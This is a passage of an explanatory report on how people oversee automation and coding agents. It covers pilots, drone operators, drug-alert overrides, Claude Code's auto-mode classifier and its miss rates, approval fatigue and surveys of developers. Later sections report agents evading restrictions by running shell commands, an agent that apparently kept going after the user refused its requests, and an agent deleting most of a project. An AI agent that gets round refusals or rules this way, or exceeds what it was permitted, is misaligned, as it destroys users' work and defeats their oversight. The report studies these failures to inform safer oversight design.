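Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares practising tutors with crowd workers on the same tutoring decisions. When the AI showed a wrong label without any explanation, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the crowd workers 76%. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. Results from crowd workers may therefore overstate how often professionals follow bad advice, but the tutors also followed it often on this task. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied less on the AI, which agrees with the experiments on mammograms and brain scans.

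Stress is harder to reproduce in an experiment than inexperience. Swaroop and colleagues used a timer to suggest 60 seconds per alien but let participants take longer, and they paid a three-dollar bonus to the best performer in each group. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress shifts people from deliberate to intuitive decisions about when to rely on a machine. That would make them worse at judging each case, but their intuition could favour either the machine or themselves. An operator who fears that a missed rocket will kill her colleagues may react quite differently from someone running out of time on a puzzle.

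Raising the stakes in an experiment has not clearly made people more careful with AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer to the AI more when it was wrong, though the difference in deference was not statistically significant. Overall, participants who deliberated longer were generally better at resisting wrong advice. People who worry about making a mistake may spend the extra time looking for reassurance, which an AI's answer can provide.

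The app-store experiment comes closer to everyday conditions than the experiments on time pressure. The students used their own phones, saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and had been told that the apps might be dangerous. The decline over three weeks is therefore a reasonable guide to what may happen to developers who answer prompts on their own computers, although a developer may see more prompts in a morning than the students saw in a week. Laboratory experiments with a timer can at most suggest the direction of the effect on people who have seconds to stop a weapon.

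## Studies that compare approving each action with supervising

Aviation researchers call human-in-the-loop operation management by consent and human-on-the-loop operation management by exception. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, the pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Removing the approval prompt carries little risk when the task hardly matters, but it is riskier when time is short, because a pilot who is too busy to answer a prompt is probably too busy to watch the automation as well.

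### Pilots who consented without noticing the conflict

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether consent gives pilots the control they want from it. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic controllers). Each scenario contained a different conflict, in which either the clearance had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the proposed actions go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing conflicts caused by how the automation carried out the clearance, and worst when it did more than they expected.

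Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example from his doctoral research, which probably describes the same experiment. Controllers move a landing to a parallel runway, and the pilot enters the new runway in the flight computer. The computer then deletes every altitude limit stored for the descent, because its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. The controllers still expect the aircraft to meet those limits. The pilot was right to change the runway but didn't know he was also agreeing to delete the limits.

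Olson explains that pilots in automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments. They check the ones that should change if the system is doing what they expect. This catches a command that had no effect but misses an extra command. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect one error still missed the error. The page was full of similar-looking numbers.

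In the same research, some pilots used a system that loaded clearances straight into the flight computer and autopilot. They knew less about the current state of the aircraft, and were less likely to notice when a clearance told them to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft climbed, they responded late or incorrectly, for instance by looking for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the altitude by hand presumably gave the other pilots a reason to compare it with their current altitude.

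Olson and Sarter studied pilots working under management by consent, so their results show how consent fails, but not whether the same pilots would have done better under management by exception. A cockpit is also a hard place for consent. An approval prompt removes the deadline for a decision only if the situation can wait, and the aircraft keeps descending while the pilot thinks.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) offers a more direct comparison, using a weapons task. In one condition, management by exception, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and the paper concludes that they should keep the release decision. But management by exception leaves a pilot more to do than full automation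 does, so the result is better evidence about whether to keep a person involved than about whether she should approve each action or only be able to veto it.

Drone operators face a further difficulty, because one person may be responsible for several aircraft. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, studied the supervision of several simulated drones, with attention both to how much the automation did and to how far its advice could be trusted. A small calculation shows why the number of drones matters. If each of *N* drones makes *q* proposals a minute and each proposal takes *t* seconds to check, then

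checking time per minute = *N* × *q* × *t* seconds.

If an operator supervises two drones that each make two proposals a minute, and each check takes ten seconds, she is busy for 40 seconds of every minute. With four drones she would need 80 seconds, so she can check at most six of the eight proposals. Checks take the same time under management by consent and management by exception, but the other two proposals wait under consent, unless she approves them unread, and go ahead under exception. Waiting is better if the proposal is to fire a weapon, and going ahead is better if it is to avoid another aircraft. The reliability of the advice determines how many of the unchecked proposals are wrong.

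### What more automation does to the person who takes over

A supervisor must notice when a system fails and may then have to finish the job herself. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system (a program that applies stored rules to make or suggest decisions), which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while working with the system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who is given a route can accept it without taking in the map, which they would have to do to work out the route themselves.

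Their experiment became an argument for intermediate levels of automation, which would relieve people of some work while keeping them involved. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found no level that did both. Its main finding was that more automation helps while the machine works but hurts more when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

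For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions twice, once by how much the machine did and once by how people performed. They then used a statistic called Kendall's τ to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It runs from +1, when performance rises with every step of automation, to −1, when it falls with every step.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
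| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. Automation reduced reported workload in six of the 12 experiments, made no difference in four and increased it in two, so the average narrowly misses statistical significance. One of the two increases was in the experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), where more automation also went with better awareness. Because τ uses only ranks, a delay of two seconds and the loss of an aircraft could produce the same value. The averages therefore show how consistently an outcome changed, but not by how much.

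The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is less certain than it looks because, judging by the results for single experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both shared authors with the meta-analysis. Still, a plausible explanation for the harm is that people remember a situation better when they have had to choose an action themselves.

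If so, an approval prompt offers little protection, since the machine chooses the action before the person sees it. Moving from management by exception back to management by consent restores the operator's power to refuse, but not the work of choosing, which seems to be what prepares people for a failure. The meta-analysis recommends keeping operators involved in deciding and acting wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern, and clicking "yes" involves them only slightly.

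Most participants in those experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), tested the same predictions with expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and concluded that the trade-off was absent. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation and its measures were not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion, at least for complex work. Both sides accept that automation can fail badly in a control room, but they disagree about whether an experienced crew, with training and many instruments, becomes less able to take over as automation increases, as a student in a laboratory does. A programmer supervising an agent may be closer to the crew if she wrote the codebase, but is closer to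 the student if she has never read it.

### Auto mode as a hybrid

Claude Code's auto mode mixes the two kinds of management. When Anthropic introduced the mode, it described three routes for an action. Reading and searching files needs no check, nor does any action that matches a narrow rule the user has written. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, on the grounds that version control lets the user review them afterwards. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

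The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a dangerous command. For `build-old`, the classifier must decide whether a request such as "tidy up the project" covers a deletion. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

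When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

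When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries something safer. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the two limits address different problems. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries, so such a run almost certainly has another cause. The agent may keep attempting something dangerous, or the classifier may be treating a company's safe server as a risk. At the same rate, false alarms alone would add up to twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked actions.

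Neither limit counts the actions that the classifier wrongly allows. Manual approval therefore returns when the classifier blocks too much, but not when an agent does damage without being blocked. A user who has to approve actions again is in the position that Endsley and Kiris studied, because she must judge single steps of a plan she may not have followed. If the agent is running without an interface, the software ends the process because there is nobody to ask.

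Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through an API or a cloud provider, though Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety data Anthropic published on auto mode come only from Claude Code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and when it introduced the mode, it conceded that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

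### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Besides the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

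Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves people's own work and actual damage, but it is much harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded. If there were 100 in each group, six harmful sessions against two could easily be chance, but with 1,000 in each group at the same rates, chance would be a poor explanation.

In May and June, users had to opt in to auto mode, and their choice may have depended on the work. Anthropic had told people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure by hand. Suppose that serious harm happens only when an agent has access to a production system, and then in 10% of flagged sessions in either mode. If 63% of the manual sessions and 24% of the auto mode sessions involved such access, the rates of serious harm would match the reported 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. The gap at lower severities makes this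 less likely to explain the whole difference, since small mishaps don't require a production system.

The flagging could also distort the result. If each mode produced 20 seriously harmful sessions in the same amount of work, and the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, the percentages would again be 6.3 for manual and 2.4 for auto mode. Auto mode might well lead to more flags on sessions that did no serious harm, for instance if an attempt that the classifier blocked was enough to flag the session. But auto mode sessions also tend to run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and would make the mode look worse per session than it is per action.

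The grading could also have treated the same decision differently in the two modes. In Manual mode, a user can authorise an action by typing a request or approving a prompt. Suppose she reads a prompt to delete old rows from a live database, decides that this is right, and clicks "yes". If the grading model counted only typed requests as authorisation, it would have graded the deletion as a harm she hadn't asked for. In auto mode, she would usually have had to type the request, so the model would have counted the deletion as authorised. Anthropic doesn't explain how the model treated approvals, and doesn't report checking the model's grades against human ones.

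The manual sessions also don't measure human review alone. A user in Manual mode may have a rule that lets the agent run any Python script without asking, whereas Auto mode ignores such broad rules and sends the scripts to the classifier. Some of the harm in the manual group may therefore have come from commands that no person had seen. The comparison is still fair for a company choosing between the settings, because people do write such rules, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when someone reads the prompts.

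As in the experiment with testers, Anthropic was judging its own product. The programmer Simon Willison commented on his weblog the day after the announcement, without adding any measurements. He accepted that constant approval prompts don't make people safe and thought auto mode was the better solution. But he pointed out that a classifier that catches 89% still lets 11% through, and he wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

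The rollout allows a better test than the comparison Anthropic published. On 14 August, many users who had never chosen a mode switched to auto mode at the same time, while Enterprise customers kept their existing mode unless an administrator changed it. Researchers could compare the change in harmful sessions in each group over the same weeks. Users' own choices would then affect the result much less, and a new model released in those weeks would affect both groups. The researchers would need all the sessions or a random sample, not only the flagged ones.

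### When each mode does better

The studies use different machines and different measures, but a common formula helps to relate them. Let *c* be the catch rate at an approval prompt. Under supervision, let *v* be the share that an automated check blocks, and *s* the share of the rest that the supervisor stops or reverses before the harm is permanent. Asking for approval prevents more harm if

*c* > *v* + (1 − *v*) × *s*.

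Without an automated check, *v* is zero, and consent is better if *c* is larger than *s*. The case for consent is strongest when the action also takes a fraction of a second and can't be undone, because *s* is then zero too and even a poor reviewer is better than a supervisor. With a check that misses 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did on its 52 cases, a reviewer has to catch more than 83% of them to do better, even if nobody is watching the session. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%. Someone who approves one database change a week, with a colleague's explanation beside it, might reach 83%, but nobody has measured that.

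The number of actions mainly affects *c*. The drone operator can check every proposal with two aircraft but not with four. Yet having few decisions to make doesn't guarantee good ones. Olson and Sarter's pilots had only eight descents to fly and still missed many conflicts. Reversibility affects *s*. Auto mode leaves edits inside a project unchecked because the user can find and undo them later, and the surveyed pilots made a similar concession for tasks that weren't critical. Keeping a tested backup of a database also makes supervision safer, even if no one becomes more attentive.

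Time pressure can hurt both modes. Supervisors have a deadline to meet, and the pilots who had to consent missed more when hurried. Requiring consent has the advantage only where work can pause while the person thinks, which is true of most software changes but not of an aircraft on approach.

Some errors go unnoticed in either mode. The pilot whose runway change deleted his altitude limits would have missed the deletion whether he had approved it beforehand or watched it happen, because the display didn't alert him to it. Willison describes a similar case for coding agents. A third-party package comes with instructions to download some files before running its tests, and the download tool steals the user's data. The command looks ordinary to the user, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. His solution is to run agents where they have no access to data or tools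 that could do harm if someone misdirects them.

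## Usage records and users' own accounts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code accepted 93% of its approval prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Unlike the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, these people were working on their own projects, with their own files at risk. But nobody had planted an error among the prompts, so the figures don't show how many of the approved commands were dangerous.

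Between the two reports, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Habituation could explain the drop, but Anthropic didn't describe in either one how it counted, and newer models may have proposed fewer commands that users didn't want. The group answering the prompts had also changed, since anyone who opted in to auto mode stopped seeing most of them. If the people most tired of prompts left first, the share refused among the rest should have risen, so their departure wouldn't explain the drop.

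Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't show whether users are approving by reflex.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, 5 of them for dangerous commands, and two reviewers each approve 97% of the prompts. The first reads every prompt and refuses the 5 dangerous commands and 25 that are harmless but unwanted, such as installing a package she doesn't need. The second refuses 30 prompts at random. On average he catches 3% of the dangerous commands, and about six times out of seven he lets all 5 through.

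An approval rate limits the possible catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous commands a user refused, only when dangerous commands outnumber refusals. Suppose a user refused 30 of 1,000 commands. If 50 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the user caught at most 60% of them. If only 5 were dangerous, the user could have caught any number of them, from none to all 5.

An average can also hide large differences between users. Suppose one heavy user answers 900 prompts and approves them all, while each of ten light users answers ten prompts and refuses three. Together they approve 970 of 1,000 prompts, or 97%, although ten of the eleven users refuse 30% of theirs. Anthropic doesn't report how the rate varies between users or how quickly they respond. Response times would help because someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it.

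For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a whole task, so they clearly don't approve everything they see. However, a plan has many steps, and one bad step can be reason enough to reject it. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). They may also reject a plan just to ask for changes before the work begins. The two rejection rates therefore don't establish that users read plans more carefully than prompts, though they may well do so.

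### Prompts that users have switched off

Settings files are better evidence of the mode in use, because an allow rule stops prompts whether or not the user is paying attention. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule by hand for Bash, the shell through which the agent runs commands. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

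Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program that runs scripts in a language such as Python. An agent that may run any Python command can delete `build-old` with a one-line script, so Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing everything. It is not quite clear whether the two percentages refer to all active users or only to those who wrote a rule. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of their control over shell commands. If they refer only to rule-writers, about 24% of active users did so. Even on the lower figure, roughly a quarter of users could be in Manual mode while the agent ran almost any script without asking.

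Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure groups people who turned off every prompt with people who stopped the prompts for one harmless test command. It also includes people who did either of these things only once.

The clearest of these figures is that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. This is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more than light ones. Some of these sessions may run in a disposable environment with no valuable files or credentials, where bypassing prompts is sensible, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

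These settings also distort the approval rate, because it counts only the prompts that appear. Suppose a user approves 970 of 1,000 commands, then writes a rule that automatically approves 900 of those 970. If the same commands come up again and she judges each one as before, she sees 100 prompts and refuses 30. Her approval rate drops from 97% to 70%, and a manager tracking it might think she had become more vigilant.

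Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one action that the classifier blocked. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but a count of blocked actions, like a count of refusals, doesn't show how many of the actions were dangerous.

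### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The paper also measures how often users interrupted a turn, meaning a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

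Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. The rise in interruptions suggests that at least some experienced users are watching the agent.

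The same figures could also mean that oversight is eroding as people tire of the prompts, turn them off and pay less attention to the commands that follow. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Interruption rates are as hard to interpret as approval rates, though, because a user who rarely intervenes may be neglecting oversight or may be watching closely and seeing nothing wrong.

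Anthropic could narrow the question by reporting interruptions separately for sessions with and without prompts, because the published averages fit two different hypothetical cases. In both, the share of turns without prompts rises from 20% to 40%, and the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. In the first case, users interrupt 1% of turns with prompts and 21% of turns without them, so the people who turned off the prompts are supervising actively. In the second, users interrupt only 2% of turns without prompts, so those people hardly intervene, and the interruption rate in sessions with prompts has to rise from about 6% to 14% of turns.

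The reasons users interrupt somewhat weaken the case for active oversight. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these proportions hold at every level of experience, experienced users interrupt to provide context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The published list of reasons, which isn't exhaustive, has no category for stopping a dangerous action.

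How much any individual changed is also uncertain. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Casual users appear among the beginners but never reach 750 sessions, so part of the difference may be between casual and very heavy users. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time started everyone with approval prompts. Some people may have wanted auto-approval from the beginning and only later learned how to turn it on.

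A supervisor who stays equally attentive will interrupt an agent less as it makes fewer mistakes, so fewer interventions need not mean less attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic also studied the use of its public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, but only 67% on the most complex. One explanation is that approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows. The real shares may be lower, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Across all tasks, it classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, so most unsupervised actions could probably be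 undone.

The agent provides some oversight when it stops to ask the user a question. Claude Code does this over twice as often on highly complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. Only 11% of its stops are to request approval or confirmation before an action. The most common reason, at 35%, is to offer a choice between approaches, which gives the user more to think about than an approval prompt she has already answered many times.

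The study shows that many heavy users have moved to supervision, and it is unlikely that all of them neglect it completely, but the study can't show how well they supervise. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action and should focus on whether they can monitor and intervene effectively. The evidence supports the first recommendation better than the second. People do abandon approvals when the software lets them, but a high interruption rate doesn't show that they would stop a harmful command.

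### Overrides of drug alerts

Hospitals have much older records of people clicking past warnings. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact badly with one the patient already takes, the prescribing software may show an alert that the doctor can accept or override. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of these alerts. They estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

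Overriding a drug alert differs somewhat from approving an agent's command. The doctor has already chosen the drug when the software raises an alert, whereas a coding agent proposes the command and the user can reject it. A drug alert also means that a rule has found a possible problem, while an approval prompt may appear for any command of a certain type. Overriding four alerts in five may still be quite reasonable if the rules flag combinations that doctors use safely every day, although it sounds worse than approving 97% of commands.

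Researchers who study drug alerts have the advantage of being able to ask experts to review the records and judge whether each override was appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which as few as 3.2% of overrides were inappropriate and others in which more than 90% were. Override rates alone therefore don't show how careful a hospital is. If two hospitals each override 800 of 1,000 alerts, and 3.2% of the overrides are inappropriate at one and 90% at the other, the first has made about 26 bad decisions and the second 720.

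Some of this variation may come from the people judging the overrides rather than the doctors. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only three of 22 systematic reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate. The underlying studies either had clinicians apply criteria from earlier research and guidelines or didn't explain how appropriateness was judged. Evidence about harm to patients is even scarcer, since only five of the 44 studies O'Sullivan and colleagues collected looked at clinical outcomes. The reasons doctors enter when they override an alert don't help much either, because a doctor could choose a common one like "will monitor" after careful thought or just to close the window.

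Ray and colleagues argue that researchers often treat the override rate as a measure of alert fatigue, although almost none of the reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They describe a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. If fatigue were the cause, they would expect doctors to override every type of alert at a similar rate. The doctors may instead have misjudged how serious the interactions were, or the alerts may have explained them badly. Showing fewer alerts would do little to fix either problem, but stating the danger more clearly might help.

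The same test is useful for Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans, so general tiredness with all dialogs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users may still approve permission prompts out of habit, because that habit needn't carry over to plans, which look different and appear less often. The steps in a plan and the commands in a prompt also differ in how often they are wrong, which could explain part of the gap. Having someone judge a sample of both would help account for that difference.

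Ray and colleagues recommend defining alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that standard, the rise in Claude Code's approval rate from 93% to 97% is not evidence of fatigue, because Anthropic hasn't established how many approvals were appropriate in either period.

Even a very high override rate doesn't show whether staff override alerts out of habit. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts in one electronic record system in 2023. When the researchers checked 65 of the overrides by hand, only 88% matched the patients' charts, because some alerts were missing there. At that volume, a doctor who stopped to consider every alert would have less time for patients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy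 alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the risk that overriding false alarms becomes automatic and clinicians then overlook the true ones. Hospitals have tried to reduce the burden, for instance by sorting alerts by severity.

### What users say about habit and deadlines

Logs record what people clicked but not why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, usually for 30 to 45 minutes, about what they thought their agents were doing and how they answered permission requests. The researchers then turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could choose more than one answer about how they handled requests.

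| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Paying close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| Reading requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming requests | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checking writes, deletions and requests for higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

The answers are somewhat inconsistent. At least 24 of the 107 respondents said they paid close attention to permissions but didn't say they read requests carefully. They may have meant that they look closely at risky requests. Others check only part of a request, such as the filename (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Someone who looks for the filename might notice `src` in a deletion command but would miss a deletion hidden inside a script.

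Several interviewees described going from reading permission requests to clicking through them. One had been quite concerned about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones: "So after that, I stopped caring." Either habituation or rational learning could explain this. Another interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

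Deadlines have a more abrupt effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything." The interviewee planned to let the agent generate the code, then test it and ship it if it worked. Testing might reveal broken code, but probably not that the agent had read a password file along the way. A colleague from another interview often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. These accounts are consistent with the laboratory finding that people follow flawed advice more often under time pressure, and they also show that some people skip the check altogether.

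Attention can also recover. One interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, and 63.6% of respondents check unexpected requests more carefully. Some users deliberately pay less attention because the agent works in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach. A log would record the same quick approvals from them as from users who had stopped caring.

The survey also gives evidence on whether experienced users supervise their agents or neglect them. While the agent works, 69.2% of respondents interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary. About half check the result at the end, and about half set limits beforehand. But 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. Since 69.2% and 40.2% total more than 100%, at least 9% of respondents must do both, presumably on different tasks. Most respondents (70.1%) said they watch more closely when the work is important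 or risky. If they do, some of the apparent decline in average oversight may come from people concentrating on the work that needs it.

People's stated limits are harder to reconcile with the settings in use. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files than to grant other permissions, and 23.4% said they would never grant it. Yet a rule that allows every Python command also allows deletions without a prompt. The respondents may be more careful than the average Claude Code user, or some may not realise how much such a rule permits. Salerno and colleagues didn't inspect anyone's settings, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

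Self-reports probably make respondents look more careful than they are. People like to think they read what they approve, and those who click by reflex may not remember doing it. Salerno and colleagues think the true share who became less careful is higher than the 33.6% who admitted it. They also cite eye-tracking research that found a gap between how programmers said they would review code and how they actually reviewed it. A respondent who admits to approving by default is more believable than one who claims to read everything, because the admission isn't flattering.

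How the researchers selected respondents could bias the results in either direction. They recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts, social media and online communities, so people with strong opinions about permissions were more likely to take part. Before the permission questions, the survey asked whether respondents had noticed agents requesting permission, and it sent the eight who answered "no" to the end. Some of the eight may have used agents that never asked. Others may have turned off the prompts or approved them so automatically that they no longer noticed, and their habits matter most here. Even a random sample of 107 respondents would leave the percentages uncertain by nearly ten points in either direction.

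Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A product that learned from the approvals of the interviewee with the three-hour deadline would give its agent more freedom because the user had been in a hurry. Refusals can also be misleading. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking but carried on. The interviewee believed that it had worked around the refusals and couldn't tell whether it still respected them. A log would show several refusals, but the agent may have found another way to do what the user had tried to prevent.

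### What damage reports add

Agents can also get around automatic restrictions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the analysis of 290 public reports, found 77 in which an agent could use a shell command to avoid a rule that covered only the software's built-in tools. For example, an agent barred from reading a file with the built-in tool can print the file's contents with a shell command. The researchers collected reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about 13 agent programs. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

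Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its work. They counted user review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Six reports involved both.

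Some users turned off safeguards that interfered with their work. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. When a sandbox blocks a legitimate command, some programs offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and repeated offers can push users to switch the sandbox off entirely.

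Whether the 80 reports show that turning off prompts is dangerous depends on how much people use agents without them. The 80 make up 28% of the total. If a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, as in Claude Code's figures for June 2026, those sessions would have led to about 14% more reports per session than the others, but if only a tenth did, they would have led to more than three times as many. The June figure comes from one product and a later period, so it can't establish the true share for these reports. Users who turn off prompts may also give their agents longer tasks, or use them in sandboxes where damage doesn't matter.

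People are also more likely to report some kinds of harm than others. Among reports that showed when the user noticed the harm, 83% said it was immediately. That share is probably higher than it is for agent damage in general, because someone who never notices a missing file doesn't report it. Similarly, 40% of the cases with known outcomes were unrecoverable, but a user who can restore a file with one command has little reason to write about it in public. The reports are good evidence that agents cause permanent losses and of how those losses happen, but not of how often they happen.

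The analysis probably also undercounts reflexive approval. Its two categories for users cover people who let actions run without prompts and people who saw a prompt that didn't explain enough. Neither covers someone who received a clear prompt and clicked "yes" without reading it. People who write to complain about a program have good reason to leave out that they approved the action this way, and may not know they did.

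## Accident investigations and reports of mass sign-off

Official accident investigators can often recover details that a user's own complaint leaves out. They read the machine's logs, question the crew and sometimes have video of the operator's face, so they can compare the designed mode of oversight with what people were actually doing. But they investigate only after something has gone wrong, which limits what anyone can infer from their findings about routine operation.

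### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

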